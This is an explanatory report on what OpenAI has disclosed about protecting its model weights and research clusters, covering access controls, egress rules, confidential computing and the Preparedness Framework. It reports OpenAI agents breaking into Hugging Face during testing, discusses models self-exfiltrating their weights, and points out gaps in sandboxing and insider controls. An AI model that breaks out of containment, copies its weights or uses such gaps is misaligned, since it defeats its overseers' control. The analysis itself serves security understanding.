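# What OpenAI has disclosed about securing its research infrastructure and model weights

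## What is OpenAI protecting, and from whom?

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models. It trains the models on large clusters of specialised computers and sells access to them over the internet, but it keeps the contents of its strongest models secret. Since 2023 it has described how it guards them in blog posts, a policy on severe risks called the Preparedness Framework, and a 2026 document on compliance with Californian and European law. How well the protection works is disputed. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company during a test, outside researchers got into OpenAI's internal code, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers with bugging a conference room.

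### Model weights

A language model turns a user's text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to predict the next fragment of text. It then repeats the calculation for each fragment that follows. Training sets the weights in advance by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files" and as the product of algorithms, curated data and a vast amount of computing.

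The weight files contain the results of training, so a thief who copies them has most of what is needed to run the model. The thief would also need software to run it and enough processors to hold the weights. The largest models require a lot of hardware, though far less than training does. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone with a suitable machine can download and run without OpenAI's involvement. A stolen model could be run the same way, and OpenAI could not close the user's account or block requests as it can on its own servers.

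OpenAI cannot keep its model weights offline the way owners of some other valuable files do, because weights are useful only while a computer is using them. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their master keys permanently offline, sometimes split among several people who must come together to use them, and holders of cryptocurrency keep keys in "cold wallets" with no internet connection. This works because the owners seldom need the keys. OpenAI must load its weights on the machines that answer ChatGPT's users and on those where researchers train and test new models (the research environment). Encryption protects a stored file, but the computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so there is always some machine on which they are exposed and some set of accounts that can reach it.

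Weights are one asset among several, and the others leak in different ways:

- Algorithmic secrets are the methods that make training work better or cost less. In February 2025, in OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, the company listed "high value algorithmic secrets" next to its training environments as things it safeguards. The weights of a leading model are a very large file. A secret of this kind may fit in a paragraph, and an employee can carry it out in his head.
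- Credentials are passwords, access keys and the login tokens that programs use. They matter for what they open. OpenAI can cancel a stolen one, which it cannot do with stolen weights.
- Customer data means the conversations and files that users send. A leak of it harms the users first, and it gives the thief no model.
- Source code and business plans are worth stealing too, and a thief can have either without getting near the weights.

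A competitor can also imitate a model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a 30 September 2026 post about one such campaign. Distillation requires only normal access to the model, not stolen files, so the controls described below do little to prevent it.

### Four adversaries

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. In November 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson named insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states as those who might attempt it. A study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND grades attackers by their capabilities, but sorting them by where they start from is more useful for understanding the controls.

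In 2023 an outside hacker broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its leading model, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report. OpenAI said the hacker reached only channels on Slack, its workplace chat system, that were open to the whole company.

A hacker who steals an employee's account starts with that employee's access to the company's systems. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes the clearest example. Researchers at the security startup Hacktron began with a bug in OpenAI's community forum, took over employees' ChatGPT accounts, and used one employee's Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) to reach the company's main internal code repository, all in less than 72 hours. They submitted one harmless proposed change as proof, then stopped without reading the code or testing how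 much further they could go. OpenAI says this repository does not contain the model weights.

Staff can steal secrets without breaking in. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder that they allege he hid behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often discussed proprietary research and product plans there. The charge has not yet been tested in court. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee who had been arrested on charges of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets on behalf of China. Insider risk also includes staff who act under pressure from somebody else, and OpenAI extends the concern to engineers and technicians at the companies that run its data centres.

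The fourth adversary is an AI model running inside the cluster. OpenAI trains and tests models by letting them write and execute code on its own machines, and it cannot be certain how they will behave. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during testing. Their target was outside OpenAI, but a model would need the same skills to reach protected files inside it. A model counts as an adversary here if it can find and use a weakness, whatever its goals. OpenAI's view of this threat has changed. An undated statement on its partnerships with foreign governments listed physical security, insider threats, supply chain and advanced cyber risks, but not its own models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it expected models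 to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models".

### The basic controls

Identity management covers the systems that establish who is making a request and what that account may do. Both employees and programs that run on their own have accounts. The systems check a password, usually a second proof such as a code or a physical key, and sometimes whether the login is unusual for that person. These checks mainly hinder outside hackers, and they can catch a stolen account if the thief behaves unlike the owner. They do almost nothing against an employee who misuses their own account.

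Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. It limits what an adversary can reach after logging in, so it matters most against stolen accounts, employees and AI models, since a model can use whatever rights the program running it holds. In the Reuters report, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described the opposite, saying that anyone who could access its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one repository. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. Time limits on access also help, because a right that expires after a few days is less useful to a later thief than a permanent one.

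Multi-party approval means no one can grant access or make a change alone. A dishonest employee has to persuade or deceive a colleague, and a hacker with one stolen account has to steal another. The control fails if approvers approve requests without reading them, and it does little against someone whose job already gives them access.

Network isolation restricts which machines can communicate with each other and with the internet. Blocking incoming connections keeps outside hackers away. Blocking outgoing connections makes theft harder even after an intruder gets in, because a copied file is useless to the thief until it leaves the network. The strict version, deny-by-default egress, blocks every outgoing connection except those to approved destinations. Isolation also helps contain the AI model itself, which has no other obvious way out. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says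 it now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. It also says the lesson from Hugging Face is that a sandbox, a sealed-off space for running untrusted code, is not enough by itself for highly capable models. Network isolation does not prevent physical theft, such as an employee carrying out a recording device.

Logging means recording who did what, and when. Logs don't block attacks, but they let the company notice one under way, if a person or program reads them in time, and reconstruct it later. The prospect of being caught may deter staff more than it deters hackers abroad. AI models work fast, which leaves little time to notice an attack by one. In August 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced something concerning.

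Companies layer these controls, an approach called defence in depth, because any one of them can fail. Suppose a hacker obtains a researcher's password. The login check may reject the unfamiliar device. If it doesn't, the researcher's account may not currently have access to the storage that contains the weights, and other people must approve any request for it. If one of them approves it carelessly, the hacker can read the files, but the network blocks any transfer to an unknown address, and the attempt is logged. However, researchers need to work with the weights every day, and every layer slows them down, so companies face steady pressure to grant broad access and make exceptions. Much of the argument about OpenAI concerns how it has dealt with that pressure.

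### Kinds of evidence

Nearly everything the public knows about these controls comes from a few kinds of evidence, and some are more useful than others for a given question.

- OpenAI's own statements establish what the company is prepared to claim in public, and on what date. A reader can compare one year's wording with the next. They rarely let anyone outside check that a control exists on every system or works. In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, for instance, the company names access controls, egress controls, monitoring and "insider-risk programs" in the space of two sentences, which tells a reader the categories and nothing about how far each one reaches.
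- Certificates and audits bring in an outsider, who compares a company's controls with a published standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. That is worth having, but it reaches only as far as the systems the audit covers. A certificate for the service that customers use is no evidence about the research clusters, and in OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) the company was still "exploring compliance regimes" for those.
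- Press reports from unnamed sources can bring out what a company would prefer to keep quiet. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees raised an alarm with top executives months before the July attack. Reporters know who their sources are and readers do not, so readers cannot judge a source's motives or how much he saw. Timing is a further difficulty. Reuters' sources described years of open access to research documents, yet one of them agreed with OpenAI that the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.
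- Testimony from people who give their names, sometimes under oath, is easier to weigh, because the speaker has a known job, known dates and a reputation to lose. It goes out of date when the person leaves. It can also be opinion more than observation: Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", which is a judgement about priorities and describes no particular control.
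- Disclosed incidents, and the court filings that sometimes follow, are the firmest evidence that something went wrong in a particular place on a particular day. A filing can contain detail that no company would volunteer. The complaint against the engineer includes the date on which staff found the recorder and camera footage of him near the room. It remains an accusation, and as National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes, the authorities have not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government.

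The lack of any confirmed theft of OpenAI's weights is weak evidence of good security, since it could also result from poor detection. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The public also hears only of thefts that someone has both detected and disclosed.

The most dependable facts are those that parties with opposed interests agree on. Hacktron says it got into OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI thanked it for the findings. Former employees and OpenAI both say there was a breach in 2023, but they disagree about how much it mattered.

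### The main documents, by date

All are OpenAI's own except the RAND study.

- December 2023: Preparedness Framework, beta version
- 3 May 2024: *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*
- May 2024: *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues for RAND
- 5 June 2024: *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*
- 7 February 2025: *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*
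- 26 March 2025: *Security on the Path to AGI*
- 15 April 2025: *Preparedness Framework*, version 2
- December 2025: *Strengthening cyber resilience*
- May 2026: Frontier Governance Framework
- 18 August 2026: *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*
- 26 August 2026: *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*
- 1 September 2026: *Path to Astra*
- 2 November 2026: *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI*
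- 18 November 2026: *Managing frontier AI risk*

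## What did OpenAI say in 2024 about how its research clusters are secured?

OpenAI addressed security in three statements in May and June 2024. On 3 May it proposed six security measures for the AI industry, most of which nobody had yet made work at the necessary scale. On 21 May it included a paragraph on security in a statement for the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies. On 5 June it described the controls it said were already running on its research clusters.

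The June post is the most concrete of these. OpenAI described it as a high-level snapshot that would change, and said unreleased model weights were the most important thing to protect. It also said researchers needed enough access to the machines to be productive.

### The layers of the research environment

OpenAI built the environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It uses Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to machines. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with its files and separates it from other programs on the same machine.

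Staff sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts. After a successful login, the user's computer receives a token, which is data that proves the user's identity for a limited time so they don't have to type a password for every action. Attackers steal tokens because a stolen one lets them skip the password and usually the second login step. According to OpenAI, Entra ID assesses risk when a session starts and flags abnormal logins, and the company's own detection tools work alongside it.

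Inside the cluster, role-based access control limits each account to the actions its roles permit, such as starting jobs in one project's area or reading its logs. Admission control is a separate check on each job. When someone submits a container, Kubernetes compares its settings with OpenAI's rules, which limit the container's privileges and what it can connect to, and refuses to start it if they conflict. Without these rules, a researcher with an ordinary role could request administrator rights on the host machine for a job, and a container with those rights can often read the files and credentials of every other container there.

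Researchers reach the environment through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel between their computers and the private network. OpenAI blocks outgoing traffic except to a list of approved destinations. If an approved site accepts uploads from anybody, a thief can open an account there and send himself the stolen files. OpenAI says it keeps the list short, partly by using private links, which carry traffic between the clusters and services such as storage without crossing the public internet. It does not say what is on the list or how long it is.

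Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so code that exploits a kernel bug can escape its container. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI adds gVisor, open-source software that intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. OpenAI did not define "higher-risk" in the June post. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced that it now required stronger isolation for workloads that run model-written code, which suggests that some of them had weaker isolation before.

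Programs also need credentials, for example to read from a database. OpenAI keeps these in key management services, which store secrets centrally and release each one only to people and programs whose roles permit it. This avoids the common but dangerous practice of leaving passwords in code or settings files, where anyone who can read the files can copy the passwords.

### A request for access to unreleased weights

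OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to handle requests for access to all of this. Each resource has a policy, which can be strict or loose, that determines who decides on a request. OpenAI explains the process in general terms, and an invented example makes it easier to follow.

Suppose a researcher wants to find out why an unreleased model makes mistakes in long calculations. She needs to load its weights, but they are in an Azure storage account she cannot currently open.

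1. She signs in through Entra ID, connects to the research environment and searches for the storage account in AccessManager.
2. AccessManager uses GPT-4 to suggest roles that would open it. One role might let her read this account and nothing else, while another might let her read and change every storage account in the research environment. People tend to ask for the broad role because it is sure to work, or because they don't know the narrow one exists. OpenAI added the suggestions to steer people towards the narrow one.
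3. She chooses a role and submits the request. GPT-4 grants nothing. If it suggests the wrong role, she may notice, and so may the people who review the request.
4. Because the account contains model weights, the policy requires multi-party approval. OpenAI says only that the approvers are "authorized personnel with appropriate oversight". It does not say how many there are, whether they work outside her team, or what they check before they agree. The phrase could even cover a requester plus one approver.
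5. With the grant in place, she reads the weights over a private link, and Azure checks her identity and permissions at the storage account.
6. The grant expires after a set period, and unless she renews it she loses the access. OpenAI does not give the period. Eight hours and ninety days would both fit the description.

The time limit mainly protects against outside hackers. If the researcher needs the weights for one week in every quarter, a hacker who takes over her account on a random day has about one chance in thirteen of finding the access open, whereas a permanent grant would always be open. He could also wait until she next has access or submit a request in her name, but the approvers would have to accept that request.

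The grant gives no such protection against the researcher herself while it is valid. She can read the whole file she requested, and OpenAI mentions no limit on how much she may copy. She could probably save a second copy elsewhere in the research environment where she has write access. When her grant expires, she loses access to the original account, but expiry does not delete copies, and OpenAI does not explain how it finds them.

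Getting the file out is harder, because the egress rule should block an ordinary upload. She would need an approved destination that accepts her data, or a way to pull the file to her laptop. Some data has to come back to her so she can see the results of her experiments, but OpenAI doesn't say how much can come back that way, or whether anything on the laptop would stop a very large transfer.

Any AI agent that she runs under her own account also has her access rights. This was a modest concern in 2024 but is a much larger one now that engineers hand work to agents. In *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, an undated job listing that was online in June 2026, OpenAI says it wants to extend Access Manager to agents and give them their own permissions, limited to particular actions, with no sharing of credentials.

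The same listing is the best evidence that the system survived, and also that the work was unfinished. One of the manager's tasks is to "replace broad standing privilege with risk-tiered access", where standing privilege means permission that is always on. So two years after the June post, OpenAI apparently still had some broad permanent permissions. These may not have covered the weights, because in 2024 it had claimed expiring grants only for sensitive resources. Another task is to make "break-glass" access, which skips the normal approval in an emergency, exceptional. OpenAI did not mention this kind of access in 2024. Job listings often exaggerate to attract applicants, but a company has little reason to advertise a problem it has already solved.

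### Changing the rules

OpenAI defines its infrastructure in code. Text files specify the machines, networks and permissions, and automated pipelines test and apply the files. The pipelines are a good target for attackers because they hold credentials that can change almost anything, including the access rules, so an attacker who controlled them could get access without being granted it. OpenAI says it restricts who can create, view or start these pipelines, and who can reach the machines that run them. Merging new code into the version that goes live requires multi-party approval.

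The pipelines also enforce the expected configuration on every change to the infrastructure, usually several times a day. If that works as described, and an intruder opened a network rule by hand, the pipelines would probably reverse it within hours. OpenAI does not say whether AccessManager's own policies, including the one that requires several approvers for access to weights, go through the same process.

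OpenAI allows exceptions to its rules. It says research sometimes requires rapid changes to the infrastructure, and that in some cases it is "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls", meaning substitute safeguards. OpenAI gives no examples, but if an experiment needed a connection that the network rules forbid, the company might permit it from one isolated group of machines and record all the traffic. Every large organisation makes exceptions, and admitting it is more honest than implying that there are none. But the strength of OpenAI's protections depends on how many exceptions exist, who approves them and whether anyone closes them afterwards, and OpenAI does not address these points.

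OpenAI says little about detection beyond that it has a "mosaic" of detective controls behind the other layers and is deliberately withholding the details. There is a good reason for this, since a thief who knows which actions raise an alarm can avoid them, but it leaves a large gap in what outsiders can assess. Sign-in, roles and approval would not stop a researcher with a valid grant who decides to steal, so the only remaining protections are the egress rule and these undisclosed controls.

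OpenAI introduced its summary of protections for weights with the words "These measures may include". The "may" could be loose drafting, because elsewhere in the post OpenAI stated the same approval and egress rules as fact.

OpenAI said that internal and external red teams, which imitate real attackers, tested the controls on its research environment. It also said that "a leading third-party security consultancy" had done a penetration test, which is a search for ways to break in, but it didn't give the firm's name or the test's date, scope or findings. In March 2025 OpenAI named the security firm SpecterOps as a partner for continuous simulated attacks on its "corporate, cloud and production environments". That list doesn't mention the research clusters, but OpenAI introduced it with "including", so the testing may have covered them too.

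### The six measures proposed in May

A month earlier, OpenAI had made six proposals for security that it thought AI companies would need beyond controls of this kind. It argued that conventional security could be robust, but that weights that must stay online would also require new approaches. The table lists the proposals and how OpenAI described the state of each at the time.

| Measure | What OpenAI wanted | State in May 2024, by its own account |
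|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI chips | Weights that stay encrypted until they reach an approved chip | "Nascent", with early products just reaching the market |
| Network and tenant isolation | Sensitive systems that can run offline, and weights that the cloud provider's own staff cannot reach | A goal; it named no system that met it |
| Data-centre security | Fortified sites, bans on storage devices and two-person rules, plus remote switches to cut off or wipe a site | Fortification and the like are conventional; the switches were a research area |
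| Audits designed for AI | New standards on top of SOC 2, ISO and NIST | Existing standards apply; it expected AI-specific ones to follow |
| AI for cyber defence | Models that help security staff find and stop attacks | In use at OpenAI |
| Resilience and research | Overlapping controls, and research into ways around them | Continuing work |

AI for cyber defence was the only measure clearly in operation. OpenAI said it used its models to go through more security data than human analysts could have handled. By March 2025 it was describing AI-driven security agents that helped detect and respond to threats.

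OpenAI said it preferred to aim for systems that can work while disconnected from the internet, with equally careful design for the networks that administrators use. Critics often call for an "airgap", meaning a complete physical separation between sensitive computers and any outside network. OpenAI thought the word too vague to be useful, because administrators need some way to access computers to manage them. That technical point is fair, but even OpenAI's milder goal is stricter than the June arrangement, in which the clusters could still connect to approved destinations on the internet.

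Tenant isolation separates the customers, or tenants, who share a cloud provider's equipment. OpenAI wanted designs that would stop a hacker inside one tenant from reaching another's weights. It also wanted the weights to be unreadable to the provider's own engineers and data-centre technicians, and to anyone who bribed them or stole their credentials. OpenAI already faced these risks because its own research ran on Microsoft's cloud.

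OpenAI wanted to explore remote switches that would isolate a data centre or destroy its data if someone broke in. A saboteur who gained control of a switch could use it to wipe the site, a risk OpenAI did not discuss.

### How trusted computing would protect weights

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect model weights while they are in use. The host computer holds the decrypted weights in its memory and copies them to the GPUs that do the calculations, so anyone who controls the host's operating system at that moment can read them. Trusted computing, now usually called confidential computing, decrypts the weights in a protected area that the host cannot read.

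NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* contains an account of how this works on the company's current chips:

1. NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The key never leaves the chip.
2. When a protected workload starts, the GPU uses the key to sign a report on itself, and the main processor adds measurements of the software that is running.
3. A separate service checks the signature and compares the report with a record of what an unmodified system should look like. This step is called attestation.
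4. If everything matches, the owner of the model can release the decryption key into the protected area.

In 2024, OpenAI wanted GPUs whose authenticity could be verified, and model weights that stayed encrypted until they were loaded onto the GPU. It also wanted to encrypt weights for particular GPUs or groups of GPUs, so that only chips belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. A hacker who copied the encrypted weights would not be able to run them on other GPUs.

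This would be a large improvement against a hacker who gets into the storage account or a technician who takes control of a host machine. It would help much less against the researcher in the earlier example. If the protected area runs whatever code she submits, her code can read the decrypted weights and write them out again. To stop her, OpenAI would have to allow only approved programs inside, such as one that takes a question and returns an answer. That is practical for a finished model serving customers, but much harder in a research cluster, where people alter the models and write new code every day. The May post contains no solution to this problem.

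OpenAI also acknowledged that confidential computing on ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities, that nobody should expect the GPU versions to be flawless, and that success was "far from given". It thought large models would need much more investment in speed and scale.

The hardware has since improved a good deal. NVIDIA says its Blackwell chips run models in protected mode at up to 98% of normal speed, across as many as eight GPUs. NVIDIA sells the chips, and its measurement was of running finished models, which is easier than training them. VentureBeat described the company's next system, Vera Rubin, announced in January 2026, as the first to extend the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that its first gigawatt of NVIDIA systems under a new partnership would be Vera Rubin machines, due in the second half of 2026. OpenAI is therefore buying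 equipment that can do much of what it asked for, but the purchase does not show whether it turns the protection on, or does so for research.

### The Seoul statement

Between the two posts, OpenAI (2024) published *OpenAI safety update*, a list of ten practices that it said it actively used. In the eighth, on security, OpenAI said it restricted access to its training environments and most valuable algorithmic secrets "on a need-to-know basis", ran internal and external penetration tests, and paid outsiders who reported bugs. It also said that offering its models as an online service lets it enforce its policies on users. It listed confidential computing for GPUs among the controls it was "exploring".

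The need-to-know claim is hard to reconcile with later accounts from Reuters' sources, who described years of open access to research documents. Both could be true if OpenAI tightly restricted a few training methods and left the rest open, which the term "high-value" would allow.

In the closing paragraph, OpenAI wrote that as it moved towards its next leading model it would need to strengthen its security, "to ultimately be resilient to sophisticated state actor attacks". This implies that it did not consider itself resilient to such attacks in May 2024. It gave no date for reaching that goal. It promised to share more in the coming weeks and published the June post fifteen days later, but did not claim there that the controls it described would stop a capable government.

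OpenAI repeated much of the Seoul paragraph in its February 2025 update for the next summit, in Paris. It said it was still "exploring novel controls", but it no longer gave confidential computing as an example.

### What OpenAI has built since

Some of the evidence for later progress comes from broad claims. In its undated statement on partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI said that security for every model deployment included "hardware-backed security" and "strong cryptographic safeguards", and linked to the May 2024 post. Those phrases could mean trusted computing, but they could just as easily mean physical login keys and encrypted disks, which are decades old. The claim is also about deployed models, so it isn't evidence about the research clusters.

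Job listings are more specific. OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, online in August 2026, is for a role on the Trusted Computing and Cryptography team, whose work includes "GPU confidential computation". The person hired would help design secure chips with OpenAI's manufacturing partners and deploy systems based on several existing kinds of protected hardware. OpenAI's *Principal Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* lists attestation among the components that its infrastructure team would "build or evolve". The listings show that OpenAI has recruited for this work, but neither is evidence that protected hardware guards any particular model.

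OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document of May 2026, gives a firmer list of protections. It lists encryption in storage and in transit, multi-party approval, multi-factor login, continuous monitoring and detailed logs for unreleased weights, and says that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with restricted egress by default. Most of this matches the June 2024 post, so the basic design seems to have lasted. The list omits encryption while the weights are in use, which trusted computing adds. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so the omission is at most weak evidence that OpenAI lacked this protection.

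Even encryption in storage may have been incomplete. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, a job listing that was online in September 2026, names "checkpoint encryption" as a project for the new engineer. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the cluster saves partway through training. The listing need not contradict the May 2024 document. Cloud storage services commonly encrypt everything automatically and decrypt it for any account with permission to read, which protects against a stolen disk but not a stolen login. The project may have been to add encryption with keys that OpenAI controls more tightly. The listing also refers to several cloud providers, so the Azure-based design of 2024 no longer covers everything OpenAI runs.

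The clearest progress has been in protecting customers' data. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), the service keeps prompts and answers encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, so that OpenAI cannot read them. OpenAI had hoped for something similar in May 2024, when it wrote of encrypting a user's data all the way to the specific GPUs that would handle the request.

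The service could also protect weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a company can encrypt its weights so that they are readable only inside the protected area, and a thief would then have to defeat the same defences that guard customers' questions. Whether this happens depends on choices OpenAI has not explained. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, a job listing for the team that builds such features, gives the goal of keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI" and does not mention weights. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report on the trial, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design. Even if the weights are encrypted on those machines, OpenAI's researchers still need copies elsewhere that they can open and change.

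## What security does the Preparedness Framework require, and how has that changed since 2023?

OpenAI's June 2024 post described the controls it had at the time but did not oblige the company to keep them. The Preparedness Framework, its own policy on severe risks, comes closer to an obligation because it requires certain protections once a model becomes dangerous enough. OpenAI published a beta of the framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses some of the same topics for regulators.

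### From a test result to a decision

In version 2, OpenAI tracks three areas of ability that could lead to severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The areas are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by planning and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended computers given only a goal.

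A model goes through these steps before OpenAI releases it:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper tests such as laboratory studies. It uses the scores as evidence and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment".
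3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report. It covers the ways the harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the protections further, or strengthening them.
5. OpenAI's leadership, which means the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the decision and may accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

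Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, so the people who judge the safeguards are chosen by the person they advise.

In the beta, OpenAI assigned much of the groundwork to a Preparedness team, which had to send a monthly report to the group, the leadership and the board. Version 2 doesn't assign these tasks to the team. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

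The framework distinguishes two kinds of protection. Safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, apply to people who use the model through OpenAI. Security controls stop people from taking the model or tampering with it.

### The beta of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used four grades of risk, from low to critical, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to grade each model with and without its safety measures, and the grade without them determined how strong the security had to be. This makes sense because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to answer everything, so OpenAI has to guard it according to what it could do with no refusals.

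The security commitment itself is in a passage headed "Asset Protection". In it, OpenAI (2023) promised that by the time a model reached high risk in any area, it would have hardened its security to prevent anyone from getting around its safety measures through exfiltration. The company's own Security team would both build the controls and assess them. OpenAI then gave three steps that this "might require":

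- more compartmentalisation, which means dividing up secrets so that each person can reach only some of them. This included immediately cutting access to a short list of named people, restricting know-how such as algorithmic secrets and weights, and strict approval for access
- running the model only in restricted environments with strong technical controls
- giving information security a higher priority

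The list of names is the most demanding of the three steps. A rule based on job roles can admit hundreds of people as a team grows without anyone noticing, whereas someone has to add each person to a list. A list also gives investigators a short set of people to question after a leak. But a researcher who isn't on it can't help when something goes wrong with the model. OpenAI committed to the result, but said only that it "might" use any of the three steps to achieve it.

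OpenAI was stricter about timing, applying the duty to models it forecast would reach high risk as well as those that already had. It planned to repeat its tests during training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It also acknowledged that hardening security takes a long time, which is a good reason to forecast risk.

The beta also tied one of its critical thresholds to OpenAI's own defences. A model would count as critical for autonomy if it could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", which means copying its own weights out past the controls OpenAI had at the time. To test for this, OpenAI would have had to run its models against its own network. Version 2 dropped the threshold and moved a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided into a set of "Research Categories", because OpenAI judged that the threat was not well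 enough understood to track. Capabilities in these categories do not trigger the security controls. Version 2 mentions "canary evaluations", which test whether a model can break weaker copies of the company's controls, but only as one possible way to check a safeguard.

### The practices in version 2

OpenAI replaced the asset protection passage with Appendix C.3, which lists six groups of practices that it "will require" for High capability models.

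**Threat modelling.** OpenAI must identify who might attack, from inside or outside, and which weaknesses would let them reach or misuse a model. It then uses the results to decide where to put controls, and updates them as threats change. A useful threat model would include the researcher from the earlier example, who has valid access and decides to steal, and identify the control that stops her.

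**Layered defence.** The overlapping layers include physical and data-centre security, divisions within the network, isolation of running programs, and encryption. OpenAI also adopts "Zero Trust", the principle that a request from inside the company's network must be verified just as an outside request would be. This limits the damage from a stolen laptop or a hacked server, because neither is trusted based on its location alone.

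**Access management.** OpenAI limits access by job function and need to know, and reviews it regularly. It also separates duties so that no one person can complete a sensitive task alone. Employees must log in with more than one proof of identity, from company-managed devices. OpenAI must strictly limit access to models, and that access "may require additional approvals".

**Secure development.** Automated tools check new code, and people review the more sensitive parts before they go live. Changes to critical infrastructure "should" have approval from more than one person, and staff must be able to undo them. OpenAI must also vet its suppliers and the outside software it uses, since an attacker can hide malicious code in either.

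OpenAI keeps staff on call at all hours to respond to security alerts, patches known flaws, and has red teams attack its corporate, research and product systems. The list of environments it gave a month earlier, when it named SpecterOps as its testing partner, did not include research systems.

**Audits.** Outside auditors regularly check the controls. OpenAI shares the findings with staff and summarises them publicly.

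Most of this would suit a bank or a hospital group, and OpenAI says it built the practices to align with general security standards. Such practices are still useful, since ordinary failures such as unpatched software and excessive permissions cause many break-ins. But C.3 does not mention model weights, exfiltration, outgoing network traffic or algorithmic secrets. The beta named the things to protect but gave few methods, while version 2 gives many more methods but leaves readers to infer that they apply to the weights. Version 2's log of twelve changes does not mention the removal of the asset protection passage. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers safeguards at length but does not discuss security controls.

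The table compares both versions with the June 2024 post, which described controls already in use.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Infrastructure post, June 2024 | Version 2, Appendix C.3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High risk in any of four areas, reached or forecast | None | High capability in any of three areas |
| Model weights | Named, along with algorithmic secrets | Named as the most important asset | Not named |
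| Who gets access | "Might" be a short list of named people | People with suitable roles, which expire for sensitive resources | People whose job requires it |
| Approval for access | "Might" include a strict approval process | Multi-party approval for weight storage | "May require additional approvals" |
| Approval for infrastructure changes | Not covered | Multi-party approval before code goes live | Multi-person approval for critical infrastructure |
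| Outgoing traffic | Not covered specifically | Blocked except to approved destinations | Not covered specifically |
| Monitoring | Not covered for security | A "mosaic" of undisclosed controls | Continuous, with staff on call at all hours |
| Outside checks | Audits of risk evaluations, not of security | Red teams and a penetration test by an unnamed firm | Regular security audits, with public summaries |

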